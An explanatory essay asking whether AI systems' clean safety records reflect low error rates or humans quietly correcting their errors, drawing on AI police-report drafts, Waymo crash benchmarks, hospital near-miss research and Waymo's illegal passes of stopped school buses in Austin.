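# Does an AI system's clean safety record show that it is safe, or that people around it are correcting its errors?

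## How people can keep a system's errors out of its safety record

An AI system's safety record is normally the number of harmful outcomes it was involved in, divided by how much people used it. For a driverless car, that means crashes per million miles. For a coding assistant that runs commands on a company's computers, it might mean outages per thousand tasks. The record can be clean because the system makes few dangerous mistakes, or because it makes many and people correct them before they cause harm.

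A draft police report from Utah is an example of people catching a system's error. In late October 2025, Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, told his city council about software that writes police reports from body-camera recordings. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), he had heard about the draft from his son-in-law, who works for the West Jordan police department. It stated that an officer had turned into a frog and that a magic book had begun to grant wishes. A Harry Potter film had been playing in the room, and the software had included its soundtrack as part of the events. Someone noticed the error when reading the draft, and it led to nothing more than an anecdote. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) instead says that the draft came from Heber City itself and that the film was *The Princess and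 the Frog*.

A saved draft would show which version is right, but software of this kind has not always kept one. The digital-rights group EFF found in 2025 that Draft One, the Axon product Heber City was trying out, deleted its draft once the officer closed the window, and that no log showed which words came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create disclosure problems for its customers. Without the draft or such a log, a police department cannot tell how many errors its officers correct. That may be changing. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a report on the retention of original drafts, and ETO AGORA, a catalogue of AI legislation, describes a measure that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report.

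The claim about the frog was unlikely to hurt anyone because no prosecutor would believe it. EFF raised the more serious possibility of a draft that reports a threatening gesture the software had only inferred from the audio. That would be a hazardous error, meaning one that leads to harm unless someone or something intervenes. If a person prevents the harm, the hazardous error becomes an absorbed error, even if the person never reported or noticed it.

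### Who does the absorbing

Supervisors check work as part of their job. In Heber City, an officer signs off on each report, a supervisor then reads it, and the records department sometimes sends it back. People who supervise AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools or a body, do similar work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person running X-ray experiments with a team of such agents. The person noticed that the measuring positions still fell on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm, and one of the agents then corrected the code. Across three experiments, errors that the person caught and others had introduced made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The lead AI agent caught between 41% and 48% of the corrected errors, many of them its own. These percentages cover only corrected errors, so they don't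 measure how many errors everyone missed.

Driverless-car companies may also employ remote assistants, who advise a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. An assistant who rejects a bad plan corrects an error that the passenger will probably never hear about.

People who receive a system's work, such as a customer who spots a wrong refund or a programmer who deletes a faulty function, can also keep its errors out of the record, because they seldom report what they find. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the old replies with ones from current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible. Presumably some of the silent users noticed the failure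 and looked elsewhere for an answer, while others accepted the bad one. The transcript can look the same in both cases, so a user's silence is poor evidence either that the work was right or that somebody fixed it.

Bystanders may also correct a system's errors, though they never agreed to do so. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a San Francisco case from late August 2026. Ben Fisher was crossing a street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell, just as a driverless Waymo taxi began to move off from a stop sign. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between the car and the child. The car stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher thinks his daughter could easily have been killed. Waymo says the sensors had detected the pedestrians and the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. Because nobody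 was hurt, the harm record is the same whether Fisher corrected an error or the car made none.

This case is on record because reports went to Waymo, the police and the city's 311 line. A driver who brakes hard for a car that has pulled out in front usually doesn't report it, but road-safety researchers call this a traffic conflict and have ways of measuring it.

### One harm rate, two very different agents

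The relation between errors, people and harm fits on one line:

harm rate = hazardous error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of hazardous errors that people stop before harm results. The identity holds exactly only if an error that an automatic safeguard stops counts as one the system never made.

Errors can be far more common than the harms they cause. In a Newswise release, Peter Madsen, who studies organisational behaviour at Brigham Young University, cited studies in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Very few of those errors led to an accident.

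Suppose agent A makes 1 hazardous error in 10,000 tasks, and people catch half of its errors. Agent B makes 100 in 10,000, and people catch 99.5% of them. Both cause 0.5 harms per 10,000 tasks, so a buyer who compared only their harm records would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

| Agent | Hazardous errors per 10,000 tasks | Catch rate | Harms per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
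| A, nobody checking | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| B | 100 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| B, checking slips a little | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| B, nobody checking | 100 | 0% | 100 |

Weaker checking increases B's harms far more than A's. If B's catch rate falls from 99.5% to 95%, the share of errors that gets through rises from 0.5% to 5%, and harms rise tenfold. A's harms would only double even if it lost its human checkers altogether.

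Catch rates vary for ordinary reasons. Draft One has a setting that plants obvious errors in every draft, so that an officer has to read the text and fix them before continuing. The Summit County Sheriff's Office, also in Utah, tried the software with that setting on, found the time savings unimpressive, and stopped using it. Heber City had the setting off, and Sever had not known that it existed. One of his sergeants was delighted that a report that would have taken an hour took eight minutes. Nobody measured how many errors either group of officers missed, but their catch rates probably differed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) says the danger is greatest when people defer uncritically to wrong outputs, because human and machine then fail on the same cases.

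### What a run without harm can establish

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much a clean record proves. Suppose an agent has done N tasks without harm, and the tasks are independent and each carry the same probability p of harm. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p, because at any higher p a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

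After 10,000 harmless tasks, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3 per 10,000 tasks. Agents A and B both have harm rates well below that, and each has about a 61% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without causing harm.

The limit applies to the product of the agent's error rate and the share of its errors that people miss, not to either one separately. An agent that makes a hazardous error on one task in 100 meets the limit if people catch at least 97% of those errors. So does an agent that makes one in 10,000 tasks with nobody watching. A longer clean run lowers the limit but still cannot distinguish these two agents. To do that, somebody has to estimate directly what share of errors people catch.

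The rule also assumes that p stays constant, which is doubtful when a company updates its software or reassigns its reviewers. If the people checking agent B begin to catch only 95% of its errors tomorrow, B will still have about a 61% chance of completing its next 1,000 tasks without a harm, and its record will keep improving until a harm occurs.

### Why nobody writes it down

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer than AI companies have. Lean Blog's *Outcome Bias, Near Misses, and Two Vials of Vecuronium* (2026) describes an emergency nurse in the early 2000s who meant to prepare vancomycin, an antibiotic, but picked up vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. She stopped because something seemed off, though twenty years later she still could not say what. Other nurses had also caught the same hazard, but nobody had learned anything from them.

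In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied how common this sort of silence is. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours, then interviewed twelve nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor staff are unlikely to explain the findings. Of the 194 failures they observed, 166 were what they call problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or unnecessarily.

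In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient but didn't tell anyone about the problem or look into its cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which may have left that unit short. Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem as a step towards fixing its cause, but only 7% of responses met even that lenient standard. The nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with problems.

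The nurses worked hard and cared about their jobs. Most of those the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay. But the profession values people who solve problems themselves, the nurses had no spare time to trace causes, and managers were often unavailable. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own. Several also found it satisfying to get around an obstacle, which made them less inclined to involve anyone else. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that a manager who hears of no failures should suspect that staff are not speaking up.

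The 93% figure may not apply to AI agents' mistakes, because it mostly describes problems such as missing supplies. Nurses might report a wrong drug more readily than a shortage of sheets, or less readily, since Tucker and Edmondson note that errors carry more stigma. But the same incentive applies to people who work with AI agents, because correcting an agent's mistake is part of getting the job done, while reporting it is extra work for somebody else's benefit.

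Even when people know about a close call, they tend to draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure or a near miss, in which chance had helped to avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one who had failed. In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who had none. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

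Luck prevented the harm in those experiments, whereas a person prevents it when an error is absorbed. An absorbed error may be even easier to mistake for a success, because someone competent dealt with it and the work went on. A manager who sees agent B go a year without causing harm, and hears nothing from the reviewers, has what looks like a sound reason to cut the number of reviewers.

### Three readings of a clean record

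A clean safety record can be read in three ways. The first is that a long enough record without harm is good evidence that the system seldom makes hazardous errors. The second is that the record is clean because people are correcting the system's errors, and it may not stay clean if they stop. The third is that safety is a property of the people and the system together, so the record has to be judged as the result of both.

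## The case for trusting the harm record

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence for the view that a clean record comes from a low error rate. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo announced these results in September, and they were still its latest in late November.

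People who trust crash records argue that road safety is about preventing injuries, and these records count injuries directly. Counting errors or near misses instead requires an assumption about how often they lead to injury. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who likens driverless cars to a treatment that works so well in a trial that doctors stop the trial early. Doctors in such a trial can act on how many patients get better before anyone fully understands why the treatment works.

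In medical trials, researchers usually decide at random which patients get the treatment, but nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo and to human drivers. The comparison is therefore only as good as its benchmark, the rate of harm among comparable humans doing the same activity.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The comparison needs crash counts and mileage for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo takes the human crashes from police records and the human mileage from state data for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways.

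Some streets are more dangerous than others, and taxis go where their customers are, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by how many miles its own cars drive in each part of a county. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.56.

Human drivers also fail to report many of their crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own to the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo raises the human rate to make up for this. By that estimate, the human benchmark without the correction would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo would still have the lower rate, but its advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or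 for crashes in which an airbag opened, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing the first figure with a driverless fleet's rate per vehicle would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes and not the vehicles in them.

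Waymo designed its method to follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for studies of this kind that Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers from Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund, helped write it. One recommendation is to report crashes per mile and never miles per crash. A fleet that goes 1 million miles between crashes where humans go 750,000 has the same 250,000-mile lead as a fleet that goes 500,000 where humans go 250,000. But the first fleet has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans, while the second has 50% fewer.

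Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust the human benchmark for time of day because the human mileage data come as yearly averages. The benchmark also deliberately includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, because Waymo wants to know whether its cars improve on current driving. That is a lower standard than sober, attentive driving, and Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines* that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless fleet "safe".

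### Counting crashes regardless of fault

Waymo counts a crash even if the other driver ran a red light. It says this is because fault is a legal question. The human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so leaving out Waymo's blameless crashes would bias the comparison in its favour.

Counting crashes regardless of fault also helps show whether other people are compensating for the cars' errors. If a driverless car stops in the road for no good reason and the car behind runs into it, the police might well blame the driver behind. Waymo's method counts that crash in full, while a company that counted only the crashes its cars had caused could leave it out.

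Insurance claims are separate evidence about responsibility, because people file liability claims when they think somebody else should pay for their loss. According to Waymo, a peer-reviewed study led by Swiss Re found that over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and new cars have better safety equipment, so the researchers also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%.

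The insurance claims make it unlikely that Waymo's low crash rate comes from the way it classifies its own crashes. They are much weaker evidence on whether other people are correcting its taxis' errors, because a driver who brakes in time to avoid a badly driven taxi has no damage to claim for.

### A second count by insurers' researchers

Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, used a different method to check Waymo's record. They took the reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and used the description of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged would have been reported, even when they included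 the doubtful ones, and many of the others were trivial.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

The two methods differ considerably on individual cities. IIHS's researchers estimated that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark for the city. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and they averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives the most weight to the busy districts where its taxis work. Across all cities, however, Waymo's injury crash rate is 19% of the human rate in IIHS's figures and 18% in Waymo's own. Some of that agreement may be luck, but it would be surprising if there were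 no real difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty. Empty cars lower the injury count without any improvement in the driving, because nobody is inside to be hurt. But they can't fully explain the low count, because Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark rate, and Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

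### Help that both kinds of driver receive

Other people may still be preventing the crashes, but defenders of the harm record can rightly reply that people compensate for human drivers too. Drivers brake for anyone who pulls out, and pedestrians jump back from any car that fails to stop. Ben Fisher would presumably have run to protect his daughter from a taxi with a driver in it. If people help driverless cars and human drivers equally, that help cancels out when their records are compared.

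The formula for the harm rate makes this exact. Dividing Waymo's harm rate by the human one gives:

harm ratio = (Waymo's error rate ÷ human error rate) × (share of errors missed near Waymo ÷ share missed near humans)

A missed error here is a hazardous error that nobody else stops. If other people miss the same share of errors by Waymo as by human drivers, the second bracket equals 1 and the harm ratio equals the ratio of the error rates. Waymo would then make hazardous errors about 18% as often as human drivers, since 0.67 ÷ 3.77 is about 0.18. This calculation doesn't require knowing the two catch rates, only that they are equal. The harm record would make Waymo's driving look better than it is only if other people caught a larger share of its errors than of human drivers' errors.

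Suppose Waymo's cars made hazardous errors as often as human drivers do. For extra help from other people to explain the whole gap, the share of errors they miss near Waymo would have to be 18% of the share they usually miss. The table repeats this calculation for other error rates and shows what share of Waymo's errors people would have to catch if they normally catch 90% or 99% of human drivers' errors.

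| Waymo's error rate compared with humans' | Share missed near Waymo, compared with the usual share | Catch rate needed if the usual one is 90% | Catch rate needed if the usual one is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% as high | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Half as high | 36% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| The same | 18% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Twice as high | 9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

To raise the share of errors that people catch from 99% to 99.8%, other road users would have to stop 82 of every 100 errors that now get past everybody and injure someone. These are the hardest errors to catch. Road users already have every reason to avoid such crashes, and they fail, often because they have no time to react. Someone who suspects hidden help might say that a little more caution around a conspicuous white taxi could produce the increase. Extra caution would prevent some of these crashes, but it is hard to believe that it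 would prevent four out of five.

A smaller amount of extra help is much easier to believe. If people near Waymo's cars missed only half the usual share of errors, the cars would be making hazardous errors about 36% as often as human drivers. That would be twice the rate the crash record suggests, but still a large improvement over human drivers.

### Crashes that nobody else could have prevented

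Comparing types of crash provides a further test, because other people can help prevent some types much more than others. When a car runs off the road and hits a pole, there is usually no other driver who could have prevented it. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes with an injury, compared with 72 predicted by the benchmark. Other people's caution can hardly explain that difference, which is more likely due to the software not drinking, falling asleep or speeding.

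The same goes for running into the car ahead, since the driver in front can do little to avoid being hit. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

Crashes at intersections are harder to interpret. Waymo had 15 that caused injuries, compared with a predicted 404. This was its largest reduction in absolute numbers, but at an intersection either driver may be able to brake in time to avoid a crash. The low number could reflect careful driving by the software, by other drivers, or by both.

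Of the injury crash types Waymo reports, rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction. Waymo's cars were in 88 of them, compared with 169 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 48%. For rear-end crashes in which an airbag opened, the reduction is 41%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the human ones. In most of them, the Waymo car is in front. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another car hit a Waymo from behind, and 2 in which a Waymo hit another car from behind. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars at a rate 40% below the human rate, but there were so few crashes that the uncertainty range includes no difference.

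If a Waymo brakes suddenly or without an obvious reason, the driver behind has to avoid the crash, and the crash record includes only the cases where that driver fails. Modest extra care by following drivers, such as leaving a larger gap behind a car they know is driverless, could explain a 40% or 48% reduction even if Waymo's braking were no better than a human's. So the cancelling argument is strong for crashes in which the car acts alone, but much weaker for crashes in which someone else has to react to it.

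### What the count leaves out

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Suppose a Waymo changes lanes abruptly, and another driver swerves and hits a third vehicle. Waymo may have to report the crash to the regulator if someone alleges that its car contributed, but the crash doesn't enter the comparison. The exclusion is fair because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit, so the human benchmark has the same gap. But the comparison would be biased in Waymo's favour if its cars caused more of these crashes than human drivers do. Neither side's count includes dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

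Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars also get advice from remote assistants. Waymo describes this as part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. This help doesn't cancel out when the cars' crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, so the rate reflects the software and the remote staff together. A passenger may not mind, as long as the staff stay, but nobody can tell from the crash rate how well the software would do with fewer of them.

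Another problem is that the software keeps changing as the miles add up. Waymo pools all its driverless miles because splitting them by software version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. The pooled results have been steady. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, after 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and after 271.3 million. Over the same updates, the reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 94% to 95%.

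However, a running total responds slowly to change. About 50 million of the miles date from the second quarter of 2026. If Waymo's injury crash rate had doubled in that quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 79%, which people would have noticed. A 10% rise would not have changed the rounded figure.

Waymo approves each new software version by testing it against set criteria, then uses crash data after release to check whether that process worked. The researchers who know the crash record best also claim less for it than some of their admirers do. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed the first 7.1 million miles and wrote that crash rates should be read "together with other methodologies".

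### How many miles are enough

In 2016 the research organisation RAND published *Driving to Safety*, which estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces, puts the distance at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. RAND's researchers expected test fleets to take decades or even centuries to cover it, and concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

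The lower end comes from the rule of three. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 286 million. The requirement is much higher still if the fleet is only slightly safer than human drivers, because it takes many crashes to detect a small difference between two low rates.

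Waymo has covered the distance in RAND's 2016 estimate far faster than RAND expected. It drove about as many miles in the second quarter of 2026 as in the four years from 2021 to 2024. But RAND was asking about proof before release, and its estimate holds up well on that point because Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying public passengers.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are more than enough to compare injury crashes. Americans drive trillions of miles a year, but nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller of the two groups, and a difference this large can be detected with relatively few miles. The mileage establishes that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on city streets in the places where it operates. Waymo says it still has too few miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths, so that question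 remains open. More miles of the same kind also can't show how many errors other people corrected.

### Agents without a benchmark

Few AI agents have a record that anyone could test this way. Even among driverless-car companies, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a former competitor, that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

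Companies have less evidence for judging AI systems in office work than in driving. To judge a coding assistant as Waymo judges its cars, a company would need to know how many outages its human programmers cause per thousand tasks and whether the assistant gets easier tasks. It would also need to check both equally, or the difference in checking would skew the comparison. If reviewers read the assistant's code line by line but approve a senior colleague's with little scrutiny, the assistant will look safer than it is. Trusting the assistant more than the colleague would have the opposite effect.

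## The case that people are absorbing the errors, and the case for judging people and machine together

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, thinks a low crash rate is only the start of a safety case. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine is a safety failure even if nobody gets hurt. He thinks a driverless fleet should have to match human crash rates, obey traffic rules, drive defensively and avoid shifting risk onto groups such as pedestrians, and that a good result on one of these should not make up for a bad result on another.

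Koopman also points out that other people's help can make a poor driver look better. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Such drivers are a small minority on real roads, and "the rest of us often compensate for their mistakes", but in that city few drivers could compensate. If driverless cars depend on similar help, their crash record while they are rare will understate the risk once they become common.

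### Stopped school buses in Austin

The best-documented errors by driverless cars involve school buses in Austin, Texas. Drivers there must stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, because children may be crossing the road. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who don't stop.

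In autumn 2025, after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, the Austin school district reviewed its own video. It found that Waymos had illegally passed its buses 20 times since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By mid-January the number was 24. Nobody reported an injury, but the district's lawyer wrote that one car drove past "while the student was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025).

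The bus drivers had not reported any of this to the district, much as Tucker and Edmondson's nurses had not reported missing supplies. Koopman says in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the reports come mainly from Austin because its buses have the cameras. Los Angeles schools said they had no documented violations, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how closely anyone was checking.

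Waymo traced the problem to a software update, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars to keep out of the way of buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

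This supports one of Koopman's main objections to the crash record. If a single update can introduce a dangerous behavior, millions of miles driven by earlier versions are weak evidence of how the current version drives near a school bus.

Waymo's explanation also looks incomplete. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, but Austin's videos begin in August, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman says that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, so it can hardly have yielded and then changed its plan. If there were several causes, fixing one would have left the others in place.

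The violations continued. On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that there had been five since Waymo announced its fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. Two or three more violations followed.

In November 2026 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Most of Austin's known cases seem to have happened before then, so NHTSA probably has a longer list than the district published. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School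 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden from the public. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. It may have solved the problem, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can issue a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the car.

### Why nobody was hurt

Nobody has published an analysis of why these passes were harmless. There may have been no child in the way. Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians were working normally, so the car might have stopped for a child who stepped out. Or a bus driver may have seen the car coming and kept the door shut. Only in this last case would a person have absorbed the error. The Austin case therefore shows that a clean injury record can coexist with repeated dangerous errors, but not that people prevented the injuries.

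The passes were also too few to show much about the danger. The Austin count had reached 25 by 10 February. Even if one pass in nine injured a child, there would be about a 5% chance that 25 passes caused no injuries.

The risk of a death is far lower than that. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023, about 2.5 a year, to vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to a copy of a Verge report on the Austin cars. School transport officials estimate that American drivers commit some 42 million such violations a year, so there is roughly one death for every 17 million violations. A driverless fleet could therefore pass buses illegally far more often than human drivers do, for years, without killing anyone.

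### Comparing Waymo with other drivers in Austin

Waymo says its performance around school buses is "superior to human drivers". Human drivers also commit school-bus violations. Jim Harris, in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, reports a total of 8,000 in Austin between mid-August and 10 February, of which Waymo's 25 were about 0.3%. The comparison is fairer than most in one respect, because the same cameras recorded both kinds of driver.

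But Waymo also has very few cars in Austin. Harris counts just over 100, among 2.1 million vehicles in the greater Austin area, and calculates that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle. Koopman puts Waymo's fleet at 200 cars and compares them with drivers in a smaller area. He gets a rate of 12% for Waymo and about 1% for human drivers.

Comparing violations per vehicle is unfair to Waymo because a taxi drives much more than a private car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that its fleet of 3,000 cars drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 1,300 miles per car. An average American car drives roughly 220 miles a week. Adjusting for this roughly sixfold difference reduces Harris's ratio from 65 to about 11, and Koopman's from 12 to about 2.

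Even those figures are rough. Many cars in greater Austin never meet one of the district's buses, which makes human drivers look too good. Waymo also looks too good, because taxis do much of their driving when no school buses are out. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars have thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. Its safety board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates. The district could estimate the human rate from its video if somebody also counted the drivers who stopped.

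On these numbers, Waymo was probably worse than human drivers at this one task, though nobody can say by how much. Its supporters can accept that and still say it is much safer overall. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* makes this case about strange errors in general. It weighs how often a driverless car does something dangerous that a human wouldn't against how often it does something safe that a human wouldn't, and concludes that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do.

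Koopman rejects that kind of averaging. He thinks a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, and that Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses that were loading until the cars could handle them. This is partly a disagreement about values, which crash data can't resolve. But The Argument's figure is based on crashes and injuries, so it leaves out the school bus violations.

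### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

In one of the Austin violations, the car initially stopped as it should have. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

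Human drivers were responsible for five of the six violations, and a human answer led to the other. The formula for the harm rate used so far has no place for this, because it lets people remove errors but never add them. A fuller version would be:

harm rate = hazardous error rate × (1 − catch rate) + rate of harm from errors that people introduce

A single wrong answer doesn't show that remote assistants do more harm than good. Assistants may have prevented many other violations by answering correctly when the software was unsure. To find out, Waymo would have to compare their answers with what the cars would have done alone.

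Outsiders can't tell how often the cars ask for help. Waymo says about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. If each answer took a minute, they could give about 700,000 a week, or one for every six miles the fleet drives, though they probably give far fewer. Senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless-car companies how often their remote staff intervene, and they refused to say, according to a copy of another Verge report.

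All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. His office thinks the January case casts doubt on that claim. At least on East Oltorf Street, the safeguard didn't work. The software had enough information to stop for the bus and then drove on because of one wrong word from remote staff.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin violations. It has added another violation, from 25 March, to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

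### Unnoticed help and misplaced blame

Atlanta's school district has urged its bus drivers to use extra caution when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop. If they follow this advice, they give driverless cars help that other cars don't get. That help doesn't cancel out when crash rates are compared, so it would make Waymo look safer than it is near Atlanta's school buses. Nobody knows how many bus drivers changed what they do, and buses are a small part of city traffic. Still, the district's advice is better evidence of unequal help than a general suspicion that people are wary of driverless cars.

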